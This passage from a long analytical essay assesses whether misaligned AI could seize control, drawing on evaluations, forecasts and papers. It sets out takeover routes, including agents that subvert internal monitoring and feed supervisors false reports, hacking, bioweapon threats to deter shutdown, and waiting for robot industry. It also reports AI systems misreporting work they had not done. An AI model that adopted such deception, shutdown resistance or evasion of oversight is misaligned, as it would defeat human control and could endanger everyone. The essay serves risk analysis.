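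Small forces have also conquered empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the ruler of the Inca empire, which had roughly ten million people. These cases show that a small group doesn't need to match its opponents' numbers. But the Spaniards had steel weapons and horses, smallpox killed huge numbers of their opponents, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés. They weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. We also remember the expeditions that succeeded more than those that failed, such as the one Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which four of about 300 men survived.

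An AI might find allies and exploit divisions as Cortés did, but sceptics doubt that intelligence would give it as large an advantage as the comparison suggests. One reason is that experiments take time. If a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, faster thinking won't shorten it. If a project is 80 per cent thinking and 20 per cent waiting for results, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish it only about five times faster. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit AI. A better scientist might need fewer experiments, or run many at once, so the limit isn't fixed. The limit also matters less for hacking, where an AI can test an idea in seconds, than for developing a new weapon.

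The world is also hard to predict, and extra effort may bring diminishing returns. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Politics and war may be just as hard to predict. But an AI could win a conflict without foreseeing its whole course if it reacted faster and better than its opponents. More thinking also keeps helping for much longer in some activities than in others. In Go, for example, centuries of study left the best human players much weaker than AI later became.

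Another objection is that presidents and generals are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and many brilliant scientists have little influence. But some of those scientists don't want power, so their lack of influence isn't evidence about how much power an AI with different goals could get. The differences between people are also small compared with the difference between people and gorillas, and an AI could make thousands of copies of itself, which no person can do. The objection is much stronger against an AI that is only slightly more capable than people, because it would still need money, allies and a position of trust, as a clever person does.

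These comparisons make a decisive advantage plausible for an AI that is far ahead of people in many areas and has time to use its abilities. They give much less reason to expect one for an AI that has only just overtaken us, and we can't infer from them how much smarter an AI would have to be to defeat everyone.

### Why the speed of progress matters

Suppose one company's best AI is six months ahead of its nearest rival's. If AI progress stayed steady, this lead might not be decisive, because defenders could use the rival's AI to find security holes, watch for attacks and check the leader's work. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarises, Christiano discusses the possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2026.

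Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Mowshowitz points out that an incident such as the Hugging Face attack might not grow into a takeover even with much stronger AI, because people might notice in time, or the AI might get its reward and not care about further control.

In autumn 2026, no company had a large lead among publicly available models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on a general capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The best downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. But companies have stronger unreleased models, so the largest gap may be between a company's internal AI and everyone else's.

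Having AI as capable as the attacker's helps defenders only if that AI is on their side. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't protect people if the AIs were willing to cooperate against humans. The relevant comparison would then be between the strength of all the AIs together and that of humans. He also doubts that gradual progress would give a usable warning. People can move quickly from grumbling to revolt once they see a chance to act together, and AIs might do the same.

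Gradual progress is still much safer than a sudden jump. It gives people more chances to catch a misaligned system while it is weak, and it makes a single training mistake less likely to decide the outcome.

### Could AI improve itself that fast?

The case for a sudden jump relies mainly on AI doing AI research. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, taking AI from human-level to vastly superhuman.

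Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), considers rapid self-improvement an extraordinary claim with too little evidence. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also be held back by whichever part of the work AI can't speed up, and chips and power stations face physical limits. Finally, very fast growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in ability. Chess programs' ratings, for instance, rose roughly in a straight line while hardware improved exponentially.

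People who expect rapid self-improvement can accept that ideas get harder to find, because the number of AI researchers may grow faster than the difficulty does. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, and the third takes just under 7. Unless progress hit a limit, all the doublings after the first would take three years in total. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow down.

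The first calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Under a common assumption in economics, if labour and experiments matter equally and only labour doubles, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5/1.4, or almost 13 months, and the acceleration disappears. It could return if more efficient software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

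A fairly small change in the assumed values separates an explosion from a slowdown, and nobody knows the true values well. Physical limits will eventually stop growth, but that might happen long after one system has gained a decisive advantage.

### Evidence from inside the companies

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI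 and saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months.

The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

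Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if growth in computing power hasn't sped up, better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had similarly estimated that employees who did everything four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

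Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That condition is far from certain, since the staff METR interviewed said that AI mostly assists people and does not yet make research progress by itself. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

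Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But by the end of November, The News International was quoting Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The companies may differ in how they use AI or in how they measure progress.

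The METR result is evidence against the view that bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would cancel out whatever AI adds to research. It makes a sudden lead more plausible than it was when Thorstad wrote, but it doesn't refute his argument, because progress could double once and then level off.

### What tests have measured

The most dramatic recent results are in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. A model had to find the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, that would give it control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, always failed. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino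 Unido* reports that the institute had not expected any public model to succeed in 2026. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was trying to stop them. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup error let the models reach internal servers from the start, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no real users or cloud services.

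Results on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, which involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and none of the "elite" ones. Together, these results suggest that AI could break into many organisations, but they don't show that it could keep what it had taken once people responded.

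AI did less well at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 per cent on average in October. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent in November. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. The models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

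In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems, and none of the 135 results met all the requirements, according to Inc. Russia. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. An AI that misreports its results would struggle to carry out a long plan, since it would be building on mistakes. But the grader was also an AI, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

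Many other abilities that a takeover might require are harder to test.

| Ability | What tests or demonstrations show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Control of a well-defended simulated network | Alert defenders who also use AI |
| AI research | Progress at about twice the earlier pace at one company | Research without people in charge |
| Coordination | More than 1,000 agents on one project for eight days | Months of secret cooperation |
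| Persuasion | Changes of opinion after short conversations | Getting officials to hand over real power |
| Strategy | Wins at complex computer games | Open-ended conflict with capable opponents |
| Physical work | A score of 65 per cent on tests with a simulated two-armed robot | Running mines, factories and power stations without people |

The results in the middle column come from separate tests, often of different models. A takeover would probably require one system, or a group of systems, to combine several of these abilities for months while people tried to stop it. Researchers can simulate parts of this, but they can't safely test a real takeover attempt.

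## How control could be seized, and the obstacles

Much of the debate about premise 4 relies on scenarios, most of which combine several routes to control: taking over an AI company from within, hacking, persuasion, threats, using robots, and waiting until society can't function without AI. One obstacle in all these scenarios is that AI systems run on chips and electricity, which people currently supply.

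### Who would run the power stations?

In a late 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers an AI that kills everyone at once. With nobody left to run the power stations, the data centres would lose power and the AI would stop running too. A few strange goals might still be fulfilled, for example if they required only a single event. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips or digits of pi as possible would have destroyed its only means of getting them.

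The AI would run out of electricity long before it ran out of working chips. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year and nothing replaced them, it would still have 60 per cent after ten years. Making new chips would be much harder. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Those suppliers need mines, refineries, ports and skilled workers, and much of what the workers know is not written down.

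The AI could replace all of this gradually, but it couldn't start without enough capable robots to keep some power stations and data centres going while it built the rest. Suppose it began with a million such robots and needed a billion to run an industrial economy. That would take about ten doublings, or ten years if the number doubled every year and two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

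So an AI has a strong reason to wait. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of defeating humanity, whether it acts now or in ten years. If it won now, it would have a 5 per cent chance of keeping its hardware running, so its chance of lasting success is 1.5 per cent. In ten years, with robots in most factories, its chance of keeping the hardware running after a win might be 90 per cent, which would raise its chance of lasting success to 27 per cent. If it expects to gain nothing from peace and doesn't mind the delay, it should wait as long as its goals have more than about a 5.6 per cent chance of surviving the ten years.

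An AI that depends on human workers could delay a takeover until machines can replace them. But waiting gives people more time to discover its misaligned goals, and an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month may not be able to wait. The need for workers also protects people from extermination much better than from subjugation. Conquerors have usually kept the conquered population at work. An AI that controlled a government could leave engineers in their jobs at the power stations, and it would depend on their cooperation only until machines could do the same work.

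### Starting inside an AI company

In Cotra's scenario, a hidden group of AI agents inside an AI company undermines the monitoring meant to find it and recruits newer, more capable models. As staff hand over more of their work, the group gains control of the company's AI development. By then, governments and armies may rely on the company's systems.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an earlier interview published by Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect a takeover to start this way. The software that trains an AI, the tools that inspect it and the programs that monitor it all run on computers. If the AI gained control of those computers, its supervisors might keep receiving reassuring reports while it prepared for open conflict. Shulman thinks people could lose to the AI at this stage without noticing.

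For this to work, the AI has to control nearly every source of information its supervisors have. Outside evaluators, electricity bills and records on separate machines could all expose it. It would also need each new model to cooperate, but newer models might have different goals or report it. Controlling a company's computers also falls far short of controlling a country.

Hacking could get an AI part of the way there by bringing in money, more computers and access to infrastructure. The recent tests on simulated networks make successful break-ins more plausible. But disrupting a power grid is much easier than running one, and an AI has more to lose from a blackout than most attackers do. Defenders can also disconnect machines, restore clean copies of their software and use AI systems of their own.

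Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that humanity could easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects security failures that fall short of extinction to give people plenty of chances to learn, fight back and stop whatever caused them. That is a good reply to scenarios with a series of visible attacks, but it doesn't answer Shulman, who worries about a failure that nobody sees.

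Even a visible attack could be hard to respond to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack. At first they didn't know who was responsible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

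The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for any response to work. They wanted faster ways of analysing AI systems, backup systems for essential infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. The exercise's designers decided in advance how far the agents would spread, so the results are evidence about how ready a government would be, but not about whether AI could spread that far.

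### Persuasion and political influence

An AI might not have to break into anything if people gave it power willingly. As a lower bound, Shulman suggests asking how much influence it would have if it were as good at politics as effective human politicians. It could bargain with rival factions, or offer new technology to countries that cooperated. A government losing a war might accept its help on terms it would normally refuse.

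To recruit human helpers, the AI needs something to offer and people who believe it will deliver. As in other conspiracies, any member can reveal the plan. If each of 100 helpers has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody does. With 1,000 helpers, the chance is about 0.004 per cent. Helpers who don't know the plan can't reveal it, but they are less likely to stay loyal when they find out what they have been helping with.

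Political influence is also easy to lose. Officials lose elections, allies change sides, and an adviser who suggests something outrageous may not be consulted again. An AI that advised every official at once would be in a much stronger position, because officials who distrusted its advice would have no independent adviser to ask. A society in that situation would already be close to depending on AI.

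### Threats, and RAND's study of extinction

An AI could threaten to use a weapon without actually using it. In Shulman's version, it deters people from shutting it down by threatening them with biological weapons, much as nuclear states deter each other. It would need a weapon that people believed it could use, and some way of surviving their response. Making the weapon would involve laboratory work, which takes time and usually needs people, and the data centres the AI runs on are easy targets.

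The threat also has to be credible. If releasing a disease would kill the workers who keep the AI running, people might reasonably think the AI was bluffing. But an AI that was about to be shut down anyway would lose little by carrying out the threat, so the threat would be most believable just when people were trying to stop it. People could also threaten the AI. Alexander mentions telling it that nuclear submarines will destroy its data centres if it attacks.

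RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it using three dangers that already exist.

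| Case | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Using all 12,000 or so warheads would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible extinction threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable |

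A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to keep hunting for survivors after society had collapsed. The study concluded that it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help and conceal what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

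*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control first and decide what to do with people later. Taking control of a country can involve relatively few deaths. The Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. The reply adds that a superhuman AI might not limit itself to the three dangers that RAND examined.

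Premise 4 requires only control, not extinction. The Dutch example has limits, though. Germany had an army in the country and enough soldiers and officials to occupy it, which an AI without robots or human followers would not have. The Netherlands also had allies abroad and was free again five years later. A takeover has to be irreversible, so an AI that forced a surrender would still have to keep control permanently.

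### Building an independent industry

An AI that could run mines, factories and power stations with robots would no longer need people. It could then survive a war that destroyed human society, and workers' threats to strike would have no effect on it. To get to that point, it would need robots that can repair other robots, the materials to build them, and years of investment that people would have to provide or at least permit.

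Current robots are a long way from being able to maintain a power station, which involves thousands of different jobs, many of them rare and some dangerous. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots that did simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. But robots don't have to match the best human technicians if a very capable AI can redesign the power station to suit them.

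Some people think an AI could skip most of this stage by using nanotechnology to build molecular machines that copy themselves and grow into a new industrial base. Living cells show that self-copying molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone can design ones that build data centres. Alexander compares such machines to the technology of the year 10,000 and says they may be physically impossible.

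### Waiting until society depends on AI

Alexander thinks an AI could wait if neither a sudden attack nor nanotechnology would work. In this scenario, the AI behaves well, and its developers release it after a few extra weeks of safety work. Companies and governments adopt it because it is useful and they don't want to fall behind China. It takes over most jobs, while robots replace soldiers and factory workers and build more robots. Sometime in the 2030s, or later if progress is slower, the robots outnumber people. The AI could then take control by almost any method, and its data centres would keep running throughout.

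On this route, people solve the industrial problem for the AI. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described a similar world as the setting for what he then considered the most likely catastrophe. In it, AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most software and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people can't follow events quickly enough. Even in his optimistic futures, he expected that AI systems acting together would be able to take over but wouldn't want to.

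*AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander helped write, gives this route a much faster timetable. In its darker ending, an American company finds signs that its AI is misaligned but carries on because a Chinese project is close behind. Superhuman AIs gain influence over both governments and supervise a rapid build-up of robots, officially to prepare for war, and by 2030 they no longer need people. In the other ending, the company slows down, returns to AI systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

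A patient AI still has to behave well for years, in many situations, without anyone discovering its goal. Developers will replace it several times, so its successors have to share its goal or have a compatible one. People could also install off switches on robots, keep human crews in essential industries, or refuse to automate their weapons. Each of these measures would cost money or reduce military strength, which is why Alexander expects competition with China to discourage them. He also suggests that an AI might break the encryption protecting the off switches, which is a reason to build switches that work mechanically.

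Alexander argues more broadly that people have to stop every takeover attempt, because an AI needs to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful takeover were 1 per cent a year, it would be 63 per cent over a century. But the annual risk might fall as people learned more about AI systems, and an AI that failed while people could still switch it off might not get a second chance.

### Sable and the chess argument

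Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an AI called Sable. It hides its aims from the company that trained it, escapes, raises money and recruits helpers. It can't yet manage without people, so it releases a disease that kills many of them and leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment and on robots for labour. The survivors give it more computers and build more machines. It then makes itself vastly more intelligent and no longer needs people.

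Critics often object that the story depends on many assumptions all being true. Sable has to keep its secret, escape, find money, find helpers, create the disease, get the human response it wants, obtain enough robots and improve itself. If each of those eight steps had an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones had, the whole plan would have about a 17 per cent chance of working.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and don't expect events to follow it. An AI could change its plan when a step failed. If it had ten separate routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would work about 40 per cent of the time. But that is true only if the routes are independent, and they share several requirements. If every route depended on robots that the AI had a 10 per cent chance of getting, its total chance couldn't be higher than 10 per cent, however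 many routes it had.

Their more general answer is that we can predict who will win without predicting how. Anyone who knows chess can predict that an amateur will lose to the engine Stockfish, even though nobody can predict which moves it will play. To foresee a superintelligence's plan, we would have to be about as good at planning as it is. It is therefore a mistake to demand a detailed plan before taking the danger seriously.

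This argument holds when greater skill reliably wins the contest in question. Even the best player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple. Stockfish can't win a chess game with only a king, because its position is too weak. We know that Stockfish beats amateurs from full games because it has done so many times, whereas no AI has ever fought humanity. People might also be able to shut an AI down, which the rules of chess don't allow a player to do.

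An AI without robots or reliable access to power may be more like a strong chess player with very few pieces. Before applying the chess argument, we have to show that the AI has enough resources to make use of its intelligence. When Patel raised the argument, Shulman replied that likely events shouldn't be very hard to sketch. We can't name the move that will win a chess game, but we can explain how good players build an advantage and turn it into a win. Similarly, we don't need to know the details of an AI's plan to ask how hacking, robots and political alliances would each help it.

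### Losing control without a takeover attempt

People could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and people can refuse to cooperate. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve them.

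If people do 90 per cent of a country's work, a general strike brings it to a halt, and the government has to negotiate. If they do 2 per cent, the government may hardly notice. Some states that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and often give them less say. An economy run by AI could make every government less dependent on its citizens in the same way.

The losses could also reinforce each other. Companies that made their money from AI could fund campaigns for laws that favoured further automation. AI-produced news and entertainment might make those laws seem natural. A firm or country that kept people in charge would risk losing to competitors that didn't, so each might go on automating even if all disliked the result.

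In this account, each AI system might do exactly what its user asked and never consider seizing power. The argument assumes that competition will push people out of almost every important role, and that they won't or can't agree to stop this while they still have influence. It doesn't depend on premise 3, because no AI has to compare a takeover attempt with its best peaceful option. For the same reason, a high threshold for attempting a takeover offers no protection against people losing their influence this way.

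Both claims can be disputed. Voters and shareholders can keep legal power after they stop working, and AI systems that faithfully served them could warn them about what they were losing. If the systems obeyed their owners, control might end up with a small group of people instead of AI. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, describes a worry closer to this in his interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. He is relatively unconcerned about extinction from a rogue superintelligence, but fears that a handful of companies will gain enormous power while the public grows weaker.

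### Christiano's scenario

By November 2026 Christiano was describing a much faster danger than he had in 2023. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario as a far larger version of the Hugging Face incident. AI research speeds up sharply, and a group of agents inside a leading company gains effective control of it. The agents copy themselves to the outside world, and billions of superhuman copies take over internet-connected infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses how uncertain the timing is.

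According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano told his audience in Toronto that more powerful AI could carry out worse cyberattacks, run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons and commandeer robots. He also thought switching it off could be hard, because people would have to agree to do it and the AI could interfere with their attempts to agree. Anyone who switched off their own systems would also be at a disadvantage against companies and countries that kept theirs running.

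Even if a company stopped work because its newest model seemed dangerous, someone might steal the model and carry on. Mowshowitz thinks a company probably can't protect a model from a determined state once the model is running on several commercial cloud services, but might be able to protect one it uses only internally.

Physically switching off a rogue AI looks difficult too. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres, and that stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. A second RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three drastic measures: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate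 Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable, and they could cause catastrophic damage or even provoke nuclear retaliation.

An AI would find it hard to run a huge number of copies of itself in secret. If each high-end chip could run 100 copies, a billion copies would need 10 million chips. Housing that many chips takes large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and governments know where most of these buildings are. Authorities could cut their power without shutting down the whole internet, provided they acted together and before the AI had human or robotic defenders. A much smaller number of copies might escape notice but could do far less.

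The short timetable also makes the industrial problem harder. Robots could not replace most workers within a year, so an AI that overthrew a government in 2027 would still need people to run the power stations. It would have to command them, deceive them or make a deal with them while it built machines to replace them. That would still be a takeover by Christiano's definition. His scenario is therefore more plausible as a seizure of control than as a sudden extinction, and for some time afterwards the AI would be vulnerable if workers refused en masse to cooperate.

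### Estimates of the risk

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano put the chance of a takeover in the following year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and thought it would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. In his lectures, he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make an eventual takeover roughly 50 per cent likely. He hopes the real risk is much lower, because people will take more care, but still considers it exceptionally high.

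These numbers are roughly consistent with each other. If superintelligence had a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and half of those cases led to a takeover within the same year, the risk for the year would be about 17 per cent. But Christiano has no quantitative model behind the figures, and says any such number is a subjective opinion.

| Who | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
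|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development is as fast and easy as possible | About 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
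| Noah Smith | AI "doom" | 0.1% |
| Prakash Narayanan | AI "doom" by 2050 | 0% |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than Patel expected. Both think even the lower figure is high enough that society needs a serious plan. They also disagree about how future AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumbered, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

The last two estimates come from *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, in which Shapira cites Smith, an economist, and interviews Narayanan, a commentator on AI. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, but he is confident that no single AI can take control of the future, because many companies and countries are competing and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

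Competition and the need for funding make a sudden takeover by one AI harder. They are weaker evidence against several AIs acting together, and competition contributes to a gradual loss of control. Narayanan's estimate of zero also depends on what he counts as doom, since he gives a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 all people will have abandoned their human bodies for silicon ones.

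## What an AI in control would do with strange goals

After a takeover, an AI could use the whole world to pursue its goal. Under premise 5 it would do this as hard as it could, and under premise 6 the result would be a disaster for people.

### A mild push and a hard one

Suppose human welfare equals √(ab), where a is the amount of land used for factories and b is the amount used for farming. There are 100 units of land, so a + b = 100. People do best with an even split, but the AI values only a.

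| Factories (a) | Farmland (b) | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | About 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the AI converts the first ten units, people lose only 2 per cent of their welfare. When it converts the last unit, they lose all the welfare they have left, though the AI's score rises by just 1 per cent. Pursuing the wrong goal a little way does little harm, so people who saw only the early results might reasonably think the AI was safe.

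The AI has no reason to stop at 99, because it can get a slightly higher score by building on any farmland that remains. If factories and farms didn't compete for land, the AI could build any number of factories without hurting anyone.

### The theorem behind the example

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. A robot's objective increases with some of these attributes but leaves out at least one. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising together. Each attribute has a minimum level.

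Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective. That would increase its score, so the state couldn't have been final.

The lowest level isn't always disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, it ends up with about 7 of each and none of the other two,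 for a total of about 14. People lose about 30 per cent of the possible welfare, which is bad but not disastrous.

The second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. It requires that, for every level u of human utility, the set of physically possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means that the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, going too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. If this holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push human utility down to u or below, however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails if any of these sets isn't compact.

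The compactness condition is quite natural. It holds, for example, if each attribute contributes separately to utility and resource use, every extra unit uses at least a fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as people get more. Each further sacrifice then harms people more and brings them less in return.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The robot could leave the missing attributes as they are, though it's hard to specify a large and unknown list of things to leave alone. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective. This guarantees an improvement at each step if they choose the attributes that matter most at the time, the robot wastes nothing, and it doesn't change the world faster than they can react. A takeover rules out the second remedy because people can no longer revise the objective.

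### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky had made a similar claim without the mathematics in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagined a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't dislike repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has found love or made a discovery when it has done neither. The forum entry *Complexity of value* compares getting most human values right to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

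Yudkowsky claims that more than one kind of omission would be fatal, not that every kind would. But each of his examples removes a value completely. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, doubts that training would produce such errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned from a vast number of examples would probably get it roughly right.

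Grace adds that people's values differ too, even after much thought. If an AI's values fell within the human range, its control of the future might be no worse for you than control by some other person. She asks what value system could be close enough to ours to survive training and still be an absolute disaster.

In the land example, the outcome depends on more than the size of the AI's error. Suppose an AI scores each split by a⁰·⁶ × b⁰·⁴, where a is factories, b is farmland and the correct powers are both 0.5. It chooses 60 units of factories and 40 of farmland, and human welfare is 49 however hard it optimises. A second AI scores the split by 0.51a + 0.49b. Its weights are closer to equal, but it treats the two goods as interchangeable when people need both. Each unit of farmland it converts to factories raises its score by 0.02, so it converts all the farmland and human welfare falls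 to zero.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another answer to Grace's question, an AI that values a means slightly for its own sake. In a simple model, an agent can wait in an ordinary state worth 0, stay at an instrumental goal worth −1, or reach a final goal worth a large amount, M. After reaching the final goal, it has to spend a very long time back in the ordinary state. If the training reward gives the instrumental goal even M/20, the agent scores best by staying there for ever. It never reaches the final goal, and the true value of its behaviour is −1 at every step. An AI that learned to like having resources could similarly accumulate them without using them for anything people wanted. The result depends on the long wait, though. If the agent could return to the final goal quickly, the same small error might do no harm.

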